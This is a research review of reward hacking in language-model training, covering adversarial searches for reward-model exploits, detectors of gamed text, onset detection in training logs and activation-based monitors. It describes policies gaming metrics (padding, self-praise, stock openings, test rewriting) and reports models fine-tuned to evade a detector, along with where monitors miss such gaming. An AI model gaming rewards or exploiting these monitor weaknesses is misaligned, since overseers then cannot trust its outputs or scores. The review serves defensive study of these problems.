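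The team used the biases to repair the reward models. They rewrote rejected responses to include a feature the reward model was biased toward, without improving the responses, and trained the model to keep preferring the better response. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to known exploits. It also includes a control, the same reward model trained on an equal amount of ordinary preference data.

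| Reward model | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

The ordinary data alone produced about 60–70% of each improvement. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test, fell by 1.3 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 0.4 for Skywork, and rose by 1.7 for FsfairX. Training one of the smaller explainers took about 3.5 hours on a single GPU, but the method also needs many calls to commercial models for rewriting. The team did not train any policies with the repaired reward models.

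### Searching for texts that fool the metric

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide the writing of its own failures. To produce bad responses with high scores, their method, REFORM, starts with a policy trained on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step, the method takes this policy's five most probable next tokens and chooses the one with the highest value of

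r(x, y + token) + α · log π(token),

where y is the text so far, r is the reward model's score, π is the policy's probability and α is a constant. The reward term pushes the score up, and the probability term keeps the text fluent. A similar procedure, with an ordinary policy, produces good responses with low scores. The reward model has to score unfinished text, which Pathmanathan and Huang accept as a theoretically imperfect shortcut.

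They tried this on two datasets about harmful requests. They generated failures for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model had learned best, added them to the training data and trained a new reward model from scratch. This made the data 10% larger, whereas RRM, another method that mixes in responses to other prompts, makes it eight times as large. The new reward models were on average more robust to padding, repetition and misspellings, but not to capitalised words. Policies trained with them were about as good as before or slightly better.

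Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so drops this small could be due to chance. A version that used less compute, by continuing to train the existing reward model on the failures alone, reduced accuracy to 51.5%, little better than guessing. The reward model therefore has to be fully retrained.

Some of the failures are also hard to interpret. In one example, both original responses help with a cyberattack and score above 2. REFORM generated a refusal with scattered capital letters, which scored −1.2. The example doesn't include the same refusal with normal capitalization, so the low score may be due to the refusal rather than the capitals.

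Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead train a policy to find failures. Their method, Adv-RM, compares the target reward model R₁ with another one, R₂. When a response scores above the original policy's average for that prompt on R₁, the adversarial policy receives

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y),

where λ is usually greater than 1. Other responses receive R₁ minus a large constant, so they always earn less. With λ = 2, a response that scores 1.5 on R₁ and −1 on R₂ earns 3.5, but one that scores 1.5 on both earns −1.5. The policy therefore learns to write text that only the target reward model likes.

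This method treats disagreement between reward models as a sign of poor quality. Bukharin and colleagues checked that assumption against a gold model. Disagreement was almost unrelated to the gold score among the original policy's responses (correlation −0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the adversarial ones. Small disagreements are mostly noise, while large ones usually mean the text is bad.

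The adversarial policy fooled the target on 99–100% of 128 prompts, as judged by the gold model. Older attacks that replace words with synonyms or change the style succeeded on at most 19%. Adv-RM also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. These models gave high scores to responses without punctuation and to those with random text in the middle.

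To repair a reward model, the team adds about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response marked as better than an adversarial one, and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working, and policies could train for three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model before reward hacking appeared. Each round requires a reinforcement-learning run and a new reward model, but no extra human labels. The attack's failure means only that this search can no longer find exploits.

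### Would a policy ever find these exploits?

Finding an exploit with a search doesn't prove that a policy would learn it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this about the biases they found, some of which may be very far from anything the policy normally writes. Pathmanathan and Huang argue more generally that best-of-n selection and training with a KL penalty both keep the output close to the original policy's. If that policy never misspells words, a reward model that overrates misspellings will do no harm.

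Bukharin and colleagues' results give this view some support. The team also trained an ordinary policy against the target reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Its responses counted as successful attacks on only about 8% of prompts, compared with nearly all prompts for the adversarial policy. Ordinary training, even when run far too long, therefore missed most of what the adversarial policy found.

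*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) measured how much of a known bias in a reward model reaches the trained policy. It used preference data to train a reward model to favour a distinctive kind of response whenever a document contained a trigger. The trigger raised the reward for such responses by 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another. The corresponding effects in the trained policies were 0.08 and 0.12, about 17–23% as large. A weaker KL penalty or a longer training run might transfer more of the bias, so this isn't a general rate.

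Other biases clearly do affect policies. *BiasReducer* (2026) edited biases out of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Compared with the original, the edited model made responses less wordy and less sycophantic while preserving their quality, both in best-of-n selection and in policies trained with reinforcement learning. Wordiness and sycophancy are common in ordinary text, so a policy doesn't have to change much to exploit a reward model's preference for them.

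The frequencies in the table of Skywork's biases suggest that training could easily find several of them too. About a third of the sampled responses on conspiracy theories already praised vigilance. The opening claim to be unbiased appeared in one in 250 responses, so a training run would soon sample it. A feature absent from 250 sampled responses could still appear in about 1% of all responses. Triple spaces are probably much rarer, but frequencies pooled from six models are a poor guide to any single policy.

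Training a reward model on texts that the developer's policy would not produce might also help against exploits that the policy can find. Bukharin and colleagues repaired their reward models with examples from an adversarial policy, and the repaired models withstood three times as much ordinary training, so the two kinds of exploit presumably have something in common. Developers may also use a reward model to rank text from other sources, as Pathmanathan and Huang point out, in which case the limits on their own policy give no protection.

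Conversely, policies find exploits that a search misses. Wang and colleagues' search discourages features that would require major changes to a response, because such changes make comparisons between versions unreliable. This would exclude the hotel review that BLEURT scored highly as a translation of almost anything, since the review replaces the whole response. Adv-RM has no such restriction and might have found the review if R₂ were a metric like COMET, whose scores fell sharply when the policy collapsed.

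Adv-RM can't find a flaw that both of its reward models share. In the experiments with a gold model, the two differed only in the random seed that set the order of their training data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that reward models take on systematic preferences from the language models they are built on, and that these persist even when developers control the source and quantity of preference data. Adv-RM would tend to miss any preference that both of its reward models had inherited this way.

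### Measuring recall on natural flaws

Recall is easy to calculate when researchers plant biases in a metric, because they know which flaws a search should find. But they usually plant flaws that are easy to describe and detect. The alternative is to train policies on the metric, see which natural flaws they exploit, and check how many of those the search had predicted.

Researchers would start with perhaps ten unaltered metrics. Search teams would have access to each metric and to samples from the original policies, but not to any optimised policy. Before training began, each team would publish a limited list of predicted exploits for each metric, because without a limit it could list hundreds of features and claim credit for any that appeared. Each prediction would have to include a program or written test for whether a text has the feature, and the topics where the feature should spread.

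Another group would then train several policies against each metric, with different starting models, random seeds and KL penalties, until human ratings clearly fell. People who had not seen the predictions would compare texts from before and after training and list what had changed. A change would count as an exploit only if making it to ordinary text raised the metric's score and human raters didn't consider the text better.

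Suppose a search predicts 20 exploits, the policies learn 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The search's recall, the share of learned exploits that it predicted, is 40%, and its precision, the share of its predictions that came true, is 20%. The experiment would measure both precision, which the dispute over reachability is largely about, and recall, which the worry about missed exploits is about. Accurate measurement would require many exploits. If the policies learned 50, a recall of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and if they learned 10, the margin would be about twice as large.

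Predictions such as "responses will get longer" would often be correct even if made without a search. The researchers should therefore compare each team's list with two others: a standard list of familiar exploits, such as length, bold text, list formatting and flattery, and a list that experts write after reading samples from the original policy. An automated search is worth running only if it predicts exploits that are on neither list.

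The estimate of recall would still be somewhat too high, because the people comparing texts would miss some exploits, probably the subtle ones that a search would also miss. The KL penalties would help explain the other errors. If a search's predictions came true only in the runs with weak penalties, the exploits it found would be real, but normal training would not reach them. A developer could then ignore them for a lightly optimised policy, but would have to test again before training longer or lowering the penalty.

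## Can reward hacking be recognised in the generated text?

Developers can use audits and searches to look for exploits that a policy might learn. After optimisation, they can also examine what the policy writes. They may have thousands of texts to check, so researchers have built automatic detectors. Some alter a text and score it again, while others ask a language model whether the text games its evaluation.

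A single text contains limited evidence of reward hacking. The padded summary of the bridge closure was reward hacking because the plain version was better but scored lower. A reader who saw only the padded version could tell that it was wordy, but not whether optimisation had made it wordy. Detectors therefore rely on indirect signs, such as a score that depends more on a text's layout than on its content.

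### Changing the format or the content

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, look for that sign with the Evaluator Stress Test. It starts with a text and the score an LLM judge gave it. The method makes five reformatted versions, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, and keeps their length within 5% of the original. It makes five more by paraphrasing the text or extracting its main information without changing the format. Automatic checks reject versions whose meaning has changed.

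The format change, Δ_format, is the original score minus the average score of the reformatted versions. The content change, Δ_content, is the same calculation for the reworded ones. A positive change means that the edits lowered the score. The test then computes

G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content),

with a tiny constant added to the denominator. A text counts as gamed if G exceeds a threshold, which the team set at 0.6 using human labels.

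The paper illustrates the test with two texts that the judge scored almost equally but people scored further apart. The last column shows the formula's results for the published changes.

| Text | Judge's score | Human score | Format change | Content change | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, concise summary | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Repetitive text with many bullets and headings | 8.2 | 5.1 | 0.31 | −0.12 | 1.63 |

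The test gives the right answer for both, but the second value is outside the range of 0 to 1 that the paper gives for G. That range does not hold when the two changes have opposite signs. Here the content change is negative because rewording the text raised its score.

If rewording had raised the score by 0.40 instead of 0.12, G would be 0.31/(−0.09), or about −3.4, and the repetitive text would pass the test. The formula therefore needs a rule for negative changes, such as setting them to zero before dividing, which would give this text a G of 1. It also needs a minimum total change, because a text with changes of 0.02 and 0.01 has a G of 0.67, and the test would flag it even though neither edit made much difference.

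Small changes in score should be common, because the reworded versions have to keep the original meaning and a metric that scores meaning accurately would rate them about the same as the original. For a good text and a good metric, both changes would then be close to zero and G would be mostly noise. Removing a fact or adding an error would better test whether the score depends on content.

Akter and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far the judge's score exceeds the human score when a text is flagged. Apart from a term for mistakes by the automatic checks, the bound is τ/(1 − τ) · Δ_content − δ, where τ is the threshold and δ, at most 0.15, allows for changes in meaning. For the repetitive text, with δ at its maximum, this gives 1.5 × (−0.12) − 0.15, or −0.33. Because this bound is negative, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the judge's score exceeds the human score in the paper's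 own example of gaming.

### What the experiments measured

Akter and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on four tasks: summarising, following instructions, handling unsafe requests, and answering questions at length with citations. They used two training methods and two judges, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B. Three people labelled each of 1,200 instances, and about 17% counted as gamed.

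The full detector combines the stress test with a component that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and another that looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. The paper reports an overall precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged texts that were gamed) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of gamed texts that the detector flagged). But these are also the figures for summaries scored by GPT-4, the highest of the eight combinations of task and judge in the same table, so the overall figures should be lower. Other tables in the paper give 71.7% and 75.2%, which are close to the average of the eight.

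The team also tested the components separately on 150 constructed examples of each of three exploits that don't depend on format. The table shows recall.

| Kind of gaming | Stress test | Correlation tracker | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format-dependent | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

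The stress test has low recall on the last three because of its design. Turning bullet points into paragraphs leaves an invented citation in place, so reformatting hardly changes the score. The test would probably also miss the invented quotations that Skywork-V2-8B rewarded. It might even miss the German hotel review that BLEURT scored highly. The review has no formatting to remove, and if its score depends on its exact wording, paraphrasing would lower the score and make the gain appear to come from good content.

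The correlation tracker does better on these exploits because it uses human ratings. It also seems to produce the paper's median early warning of three checkpoints, measured from the first alarm to the point where people prefer the policy's responses less than half the time. In the summarisation experiment, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth, and the tracker raised an alarm at the fourth. However, the published procedure reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms during them. It also uses human labels only during calibration and occasional checks, but the tracker needs human ratings at every checkpoint where it measures the correlation.

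The three-checkpoint lead is therefore weak evidence that altering texts gives an early warning. Other methods compare successive checkpoints or examine the policy's internal activity. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of reward hacking often appear in this activity before they appear in the final text.

The stress test generalises to some extent. With three new kinds of edit, including reordering sentences and changing the tone, the full detector's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell only from 0.734 to 0.709. It was less robust when the team used a description of the test to fine-tune models to evade it. Recall fell to 68.7%, and the share of clean texts flagged rose from 5.1% to 12.3%. A developer who adds the test to the training reward should expect similar pressure, because the policy would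 then also be optimised against the test.

### When gamed texts are rare

A precision of 74% applies only where gaming is about as common as it was in the experiment. The table shows how precision falls when gaming is rarer. It assumes a detector that flags 78.6% of gamed texts and 6.2% of clean ones, the rates Akter and colleagues report for their standard settings. The counts are for 10,000 texts.

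| Share of texts gamed | Gamed texts flagged | Clean texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1,336 | 515 | 72% |
| 5% | 393 | 589 | 40% |
| 1% | 79 | 614 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 619 | 1% |

If 1% of texts were gamed, a person checking the flagged texts would find about eight clean ones for every gamed one. Stricter checks on the rewritten versions reduced the share of clean texts flagged to 3.1%, but they also reduced recall to 71.3%, and only about 19% of flags would be correct if 1% of texts were gamed. For half the flags to be correct at the original recall, the detector could flag no more than about 0.8% of clean texts.

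Gaming can be much more common than this. The policy trained on BLEURT kept repeating the hotel review, for example, but that is obvious without a detector. Detectors matter more for milder exploits, for which 1% is a plausible rate. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in code, lists rates from 0% to 1.4% for unambiguous problems, though code is only a rough guide to other text.

A developer deciding whether to release a policy may only need to know whether optimisation has made gaming more common, not which texts are gamed. They can check this by comparing how often the detector flags texts from the original and optimised models. Suppose the original model never games the metric. If 17% of the optimised model's texts are gamed, the detector flags 18.5% of all its texts, compared with 6.2% of the original's. About 110 texts from each model would give an 80% chance of finding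 a statistically significant difference. If only 1% are gamed, the detector flags 6.9% of the optimised model's texts, and the developer needs about 18,000 texts from each model for the same chance.

The comparison also assumes that the detector flags the same share of clean texts from both models. Suppose a policy learns to add headings where they help the reader, so the detector flags 7% of its clean texts instead of 6.2%. The result would look the same as about 1% gaming. Akter and colleagues found that their detector flagged only 3.2% of legitimate improvements, which is encouraging, but they describe these as improvements in content. They acknowledge that useful headings are harder to tell from gaming when a policy is following instructions.

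### Asking a language model

A detector based on a language model can look for any kind of gaming, not just the kinds that a particular edit reveals. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets with 92,761 rows into one benchmark for such detectors. They tested six language models on 5,021 texts from six of the datasets. The other five are two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about models that pretend to share their trainers' aims, and two about tool-using agents, which the team added after the experiments.

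| Dataset | Texts tested | Tasks | Source of the gamed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | Short writing and coding tasks | GPT-4o, prompted to game |
| Jozdien's realistic reward hacks | 1,605 | Literary questions and code | Claude Sonnet 4, prompted |
| TRACE | 517 | Multi-turn coding with simulated tools | Claude Opus 4.5, prompted |
| MALT | 419 | Multi-turn software and research tasks | Various models, some prompted |
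| Countdown-Code | 334 | Arithmetic game with an editable test file | o4-mini, unprompted |
| Matonski prompts | 100 | Computing tasks with the answers in a readable file | GPT-OSS-20B, prompted |

Each detector was given the prompt and the response, and output a probability that the response was reward hacking. The best detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random reward-hacking response above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, had an AUROC of 0.817 and flagged 35% of the clean responses.

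About half the texts in these tests were gamed. If gamed texts are much rarer in practice, most flags could be wrong despite high accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged the fewest clean texts, 2.2%, and its accuracy of 93.4% implies that it caught about 89% of the gamed ones. If 1% of texts were gamed, about 29% of its flags would be right, which is much better than 11%, but most would still be false alarms.

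The detectors did worse on multi-turn tool use. For the four strongest models tested on all six datasets, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on MALT and TRACE than on the other four. MALT is a collection of natural and prompted agent behaviour from METR (2025), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. The two datasets also differ from the others in length, format, type of gaming and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause. The gap matters less to developers of translation or summarisation systems. For them, the most relevant part of the benchmark is what Quan and colleagues call output style gaming, which in this release means padding. Qwen 3.5 Flash was right on 95.3% of the style examples, the highest accuracy of any detector with published results for this category.

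### Prompts that give the metric away

Detection would probably work less well for learned metrics than the result on style suggests. All 2,261 style examples come from School of Reward Hacks and the literary part of Jozdien's dataset. In School of Reward Hacks, the prompt states how the response will be scored. One prompt asks for a recommendation letter and states that the score will depend partly on the number of positive words. The gamed response adds superlatives without supporting evidence. A detector can read the scoring rule and check whether the response raises the score at the expense of the letter's quality.

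The prompt for a system trained on a learned metric doesn't state what the metric over-rewards, and often the developer doesn't know either. The detector's input would be a request for a letter and a letter with too many superlatives, which might just be bad writing.

Jozdien's dataset supplied 1,605 texts, so at least 656 of the style examples, or 29%, come from School of Reward Hacks and have prompts that state the metric. The true share is higher because some of Jozdien's texts are code, which is a separate category. Quan and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for style examples with and without a stated metric. Researchers could easily measure the effect by deleting the scoring rule from each prompt and running the detectors again on the same responses. If accuracy on style fell sharply, the 95% would mostly measure how well the detectors match a response to a known rule.

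The gamed style examples also came from language models prompted to produce them, not from policies trained on a metric. A prompted model may exaggerate the exploit. Training on a metric can instead favour a slight change that no one would think to request, such as extra spaces between words.

Training a detector on existing examples doesn't reliably solve this. Quan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on five of the datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset. AUROC on Jozdien's dataset rose from 0.745 to 0.984, but on School of Reward Hacks it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. When the training data included texts from all six datasets, AUROC on unseen prompts was 0.997. The detector had evidently learned patterns specific to its training datasets, and some of these misled it on a new one.

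Simple features of the text, such as length, may not help much either. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) compared responses from policies being trained on reasoning problems. At one checkpoint, hacked responses averaged 2,382 characters and the others 2,263, a difference far too small to show whether an individual response was hacked.

### Reading texts in batches

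Some exploits become visible only when many texts are compared. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) gives an example from optimised policies. GPT-4o scored batches of responses from 0 to 1, once for strange punctuation, repeated words and nonsense, and once for templated structure and repeated openings or endings. Nearly all responses from the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, opened with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then changed direction with "However". The Llama models showed milder patterns, such as opening with "Certainly".

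A single response that begins with "Unfortunately" is unremarkable, so a detector that checks responses one at a time would have no basis for flagging it. Many of the templated responses were also truthful. The paper suggests that the policy had learned a stylistic shortcut that earned high rewards regardless of content. Developers could check this by deleting the opening and scoring the responses again. If the scores fall and readers find the shorter versions no worse, the opening is an exploit.

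Reading texts in batches works best for common patterns. An exploit that appears in 1% of texts would be missing from about 60% of batches of fifty and would appear only once in most of the others. The reader also needs a batch from the original model for comparison, since many models open with stock phrases before any optimisation.

### The missing test set

None of these results shows how well detectors recognise gaming of a learned metric when the model was not told to game it. Measuring this would require a labelled collection of texts from policies that learned to game such a metric through ordinary optimisation, and texts that scored higher because they were better. If a public collection like this exists, work on detectors has not used it.

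RewardHackBench, the test set from *HARVE*, has 1,203 pairs of good and hacked responses. Each hacked response keeps the good one's length, structure and register, so a detector can't succeed by noticing that a text is long or has many headings. However, the hacked responses are constructed, each with one chosen flaw. They can show whether a detector recognises known exploits, but they can't show whether those exploits resemble what a policy would learn.

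Researchers who study reward hacking in code are further ahead. *SimHack* (2026) records training runs step by step on 992 programming problems where the policy can pass by rewriting the tests, and on another 950 where it can hard-code the answers to visible examples. The team plans to release the records. Labelling takes little work because a program can check whether a policy has rewritten a test, whereas no program can decide whether an extra sentence in a summary is useful.

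Producing the gamed texts can also be difficult. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes failed attempts to elicit reward hacking in code through reinforcement learning under many settings. Learned metrics should be easier to game, since the translation policies in Yan and colleagues' work and best-of-n sampling in Gao and colleagues' experiments both gamed them without any encouragement. The main expense would be paying people to label the texts, and their labels would contain some mistakes.

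To build the collection, researchers could optimise several policies against several learned metrics and save texts throughout each run. For each prompt, people would compare an optimised text with one from the original model, without knowing which was which. An optimised text with a higher proxy score would count as gamed if people found it clearly worse and as a real improvement if they found it clearly better. Texts that people found about equal would need a separate label, because a useless opening phrase can raise the score without making a response noticeably worse.

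The gamed and improved texts should have similar lengths, formats and gains in proxy score, and should come from the same checkpoints as far as possible. If most of the gamed texts came from late in training and most of the improved texts from early on, a detector could score well by recognising late-training style. Researchers would test detectors only on metrics and policies that were not used to build them. With 2,000 improved texts, they could measure a 1% false-alarm rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, precisely enough to tell whether the detector would be useful when gaming is rare.

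The most informative comparison would be with a language model that grades only the quality of each text, without reference to reward hacking. If it separated the gamed texts from the improvements as well as the specialised detectors did, the detectors would be recognising bad writing, and developers would do better to work on a more accurate reference score. A specialised detector would be worth having if it also caught gamed texts that the grader rated highly, because those are the most likely to pass an ordinary evaluation.

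## Can reward hacking be caught while training is under way?

In a training run from Wang and colleagues' work on rubric-based reinforcement learning, closing phrases such as "feel free to ask" appeared in 20% of the top-scoring medical answers at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. Each answer would have looked harmless on its own, but comparing a batch from step 50 with one from step 111 would have shown that these phrases were spreading.

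The comparison doesn't need many texts. If a phrase appears in 5% of early texts and 20% of later ones, about 75 texts from each checkpoint give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Checking 1,000 phrases at once would take about 230 texts from each checkpoint, because the threshold must be stricter to limit false alarms.

Interpreting the drift is harder, because training is supposed to change the policy. A useful change, such as learning to answer the question in the first sentence, also causes drift and raises the proxy score. A detector must determine whether a feature is becoming more common because it improves the text or because the metric overrates it.

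### Planting a bias to date the onset

To test detectors on training runs, researchers need to know when reward hacking began. Wang and colleagues built an environment called CHERRL that makes this measurable. Two LLM judges read every output. A clean judge grades it against a rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a second judge checks only whether it has one chosen feature. The policy's reward is

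J_biased = J_clean + α · b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main runs. Training uses only the total, but the researchers record both parts.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which consists of medical questions. In four separate runs on each dataset, they biased the second judge to reward particular words, a warm tone, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed format. Six of the eight runs showed reward hacking. The exceptions were the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench. The team suspects that these features were too rare in ordinary answers for the policy to discover them in time.

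A shortcut spreads gradually, so the team needs a rule for dating its onset. They track two quantities, each averaged over five steps. The reward gap is the average difference between the biased and clean scores. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means the second judge found the feature in a fifth of the outputs. Among outputs with a biased score of at least 0.99, shortcut prevalence is the share that match a text pattern for the shortcut. Onset is the first step at which both quantities reach their thresholds. The team tries every combination of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four prevalence thresholds (from 15% to 30%), and takes the most common of the twelve onset steps.

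This rule finds the step at which a shortcut becomes common, which may not be when quality starts to fall. The clean score cancels out of the gap and affects prevalence only by helping to decide which outputs count as top-scoring. The top-scoring group also over-represents outputs that use the shortcut, because an output with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to enter the group, compared with 0.99 without it.

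On HealthBench's own evaluation, the original model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The policies trained with the word and tone biases learned the shortcuts but still scored slightly higher than the original model, at 44.4 and 43.2. The policy that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1. On an instruction-following test, all three policies that gamed the judge on VerInstruct scored below the original model.

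### Why some biases take longer to find

The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues explain the differences with an odds ratio, which measures whether a feature tends to accompany good answers early in training:

OR = [P(B | T) / (1 − P(B | T))] / [P(B | not T) / (1 − P(B | not T))].

Here B means an answer has the feature, and T means its clean score is above 0.5. If a feature appears in 10% of answers where T holds and 5% of the others, the odds ratio is (0.10/0.90)/(0.05/0.95), or about 2.1. A ratio of 1 means no association. The team calculated the odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any of the onsets.

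| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |

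Within each dataset, the higher the odds ratio, the earlier the onset. The proposed mechanism is that rewarding good answers also reinforces features that tend to accompany them. This would help those features spread but hinder self-praise, which was more common in poor answers.

Across all six runs the rank correlation is −0.83, which would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The odds ratios are also imprecise. When the team repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the odds ratio varied from 0.86 to 0.95 for the format bias and from 0.79 to 0.91 for the words on HealthBench. These ranges overlap, yet the format onsets fell between steps 262 and 316 and the word onsets between steps 70 and 133. The odds ratio may explain why self-praise came so late, but it doesn't explain the gap between words and format.

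When Wang and colleagues simply asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded 95% to 100% of the time for words, tone and self-praise, but only 66% of the time for the format. They use this difficulty to explain why the format spread slowly after its onset, and it could also have delayed the onset.

Chance also affects when hacking begins. *SimHack* repeated coding runs with identical settings and found that the onset, which it defines as the first step at which at least half the outputs are hacked, varied considerably. Using the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others with the same settings gave an average error of 24%. Text generation may be more or less variable than coding, but a difference such as 91 versus 116 in CHERRL could easily be due to chance, although the difference between 68 and 478 is too large for that.

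The same work suggests that developers could estimate the risk of reward hacking before training starts. Its simulator learned from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model how hacked, correct and other outputs reinforce one another. It then predicted the median onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11% across eight new training set-ups. The initial rate of hacking was not enough to predict the onset, which also depended on the order of the training problems, the learning rate and the number of outputs per problem. But the simulator needs a label for every output, which is hard to supply when the exploit is an unknown bias in a learned metric.

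Developers have to read samples more often when a reward hack spreads quickly. The words on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% of top-scoring outputs in 18 steps, while the format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Someone reading samples every 50 steps would have caught the format while it was still uncommon, but might not have noticed the words until they were in most top-scoring outputs.

### An agent that reads the training log

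Wang and colleagues also built a detector, an LLM agent that reads a training run's log and estimates when reward hacking began. The log contains the rubric and each sample's step, prompt, output and total score. It leaves out the clean score, the bonus and any mention of the planted bias.

The agent typically starts by comparing early and late outputs and proposing a shortcut the model may have learned. It then writes code to count how often the shortcut appears at several checkpoints, and closely examines the stretch of training where the count rises. In one run on VerInstruct, where certain words earned a bonus, the agent noticed that phrases about empowerment were spreading, though it didn't know which words earned the bonus.

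The table compares it with two alternatives that use the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus. One is Claude Code, a general coding agent, which was given the same log and told to look for reward hacking. The other is a fixed monitor that reads three outputs and the policy's reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and judges each step separately.

| Run | Reference onset | Detection agent | General coding agent | Fixed monitor |
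|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 86 | 96 | missed |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | 91 | missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 474 | missed |
| Total error in steps | | 120 | 198 | 217 on three runs |

Claude Code did worse with three Claude models than with Qwen3.5-plus, with total errors of 269 to 420 steps. Most of the detection agent's error came from the format run, where its estimate was still within the wide range of plausible onsets. Its errors on the other five runs totaled 38 steps.

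The fixed monitor missed every run on HealthBench, even when it was shown the scores. This fits the idea that drift is visible only when checkpoints are compared. An agent that compares too few checkpoints can also go wrong. In a development run with an older model, the agent looked almost entirely at the first and last steps and put the onset at step 631, where the shortcut was obvious, instead of step 116.

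The comparison with Claude Code shows that the specialised set-up helps, but not which part of it is responsible. The detection agent has tools that check for signatures of known shortcuts, and all four planted biases are of familiar types, so some of the gain may come from knowing what to look for.

It also doesn't always identify the shortcut correctly. In the run that rewarded a warm tone, it labelled the problem as padding with commentary about the answer. A developer could use that alarm to choose an earlier checkpoint, but they might then fix the wrong flaw in the judge.

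More seriously, the agent reads the log after the run has finished. At step 100 of a live run, it could not look ahead to step 400 to see what the policy is turning into. Every log in the test also came from a run with reward hacking, so the test did not measure false alarms. Even if the agent raised no alarm on CHERRL's two unaffected runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%, at the 95% confidence level.

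Both gaps would be cheap to fill, since the agent costs about five cents per log. Researchers could run it on each existing log cut off at step 50, then at step 100 and so on, and record when it first raises an alarm. Runs without a planted bias could serve as controls, once researchers had checked that the policy hadn't found a natural flaw in the clean judge. Addressing other limits would take new training runs, because CHERRL's results come from one small policy with one planted bias per run.

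### Signals inside the policy

A policy's internal activity might reveal reward hacking that its text doesn't. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, a 2026 workshop paper, builds a monitor from two sets of models, one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that game a stated scoring rule. The base models were versions of Qwen, Llama and Falcon with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

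For each token, the monitor takes the activity in the model's last four layers. A small network called a sparse autoencoder rewrites this activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, to make it easier to classify. A linear classifier then estimates the probability that the activity came from a model trained to reward hack. The monitor averages these probabilities over the tokens and layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

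The paper tested the monitor on models it hadn't seen, whose training data contained between 5% and 90% gamed examples. The monitor's probabilities generally rose with the share of gamed examples. At 5%, its verdicts matched GPT-4o's labels with F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.91. The F1 score was 1.000 for models trained only on ordinary data, which should have produced no gaming to detect. The scores therefore probably include agreement on clean responses, and recall on gamed responses could be lower than they suggest.

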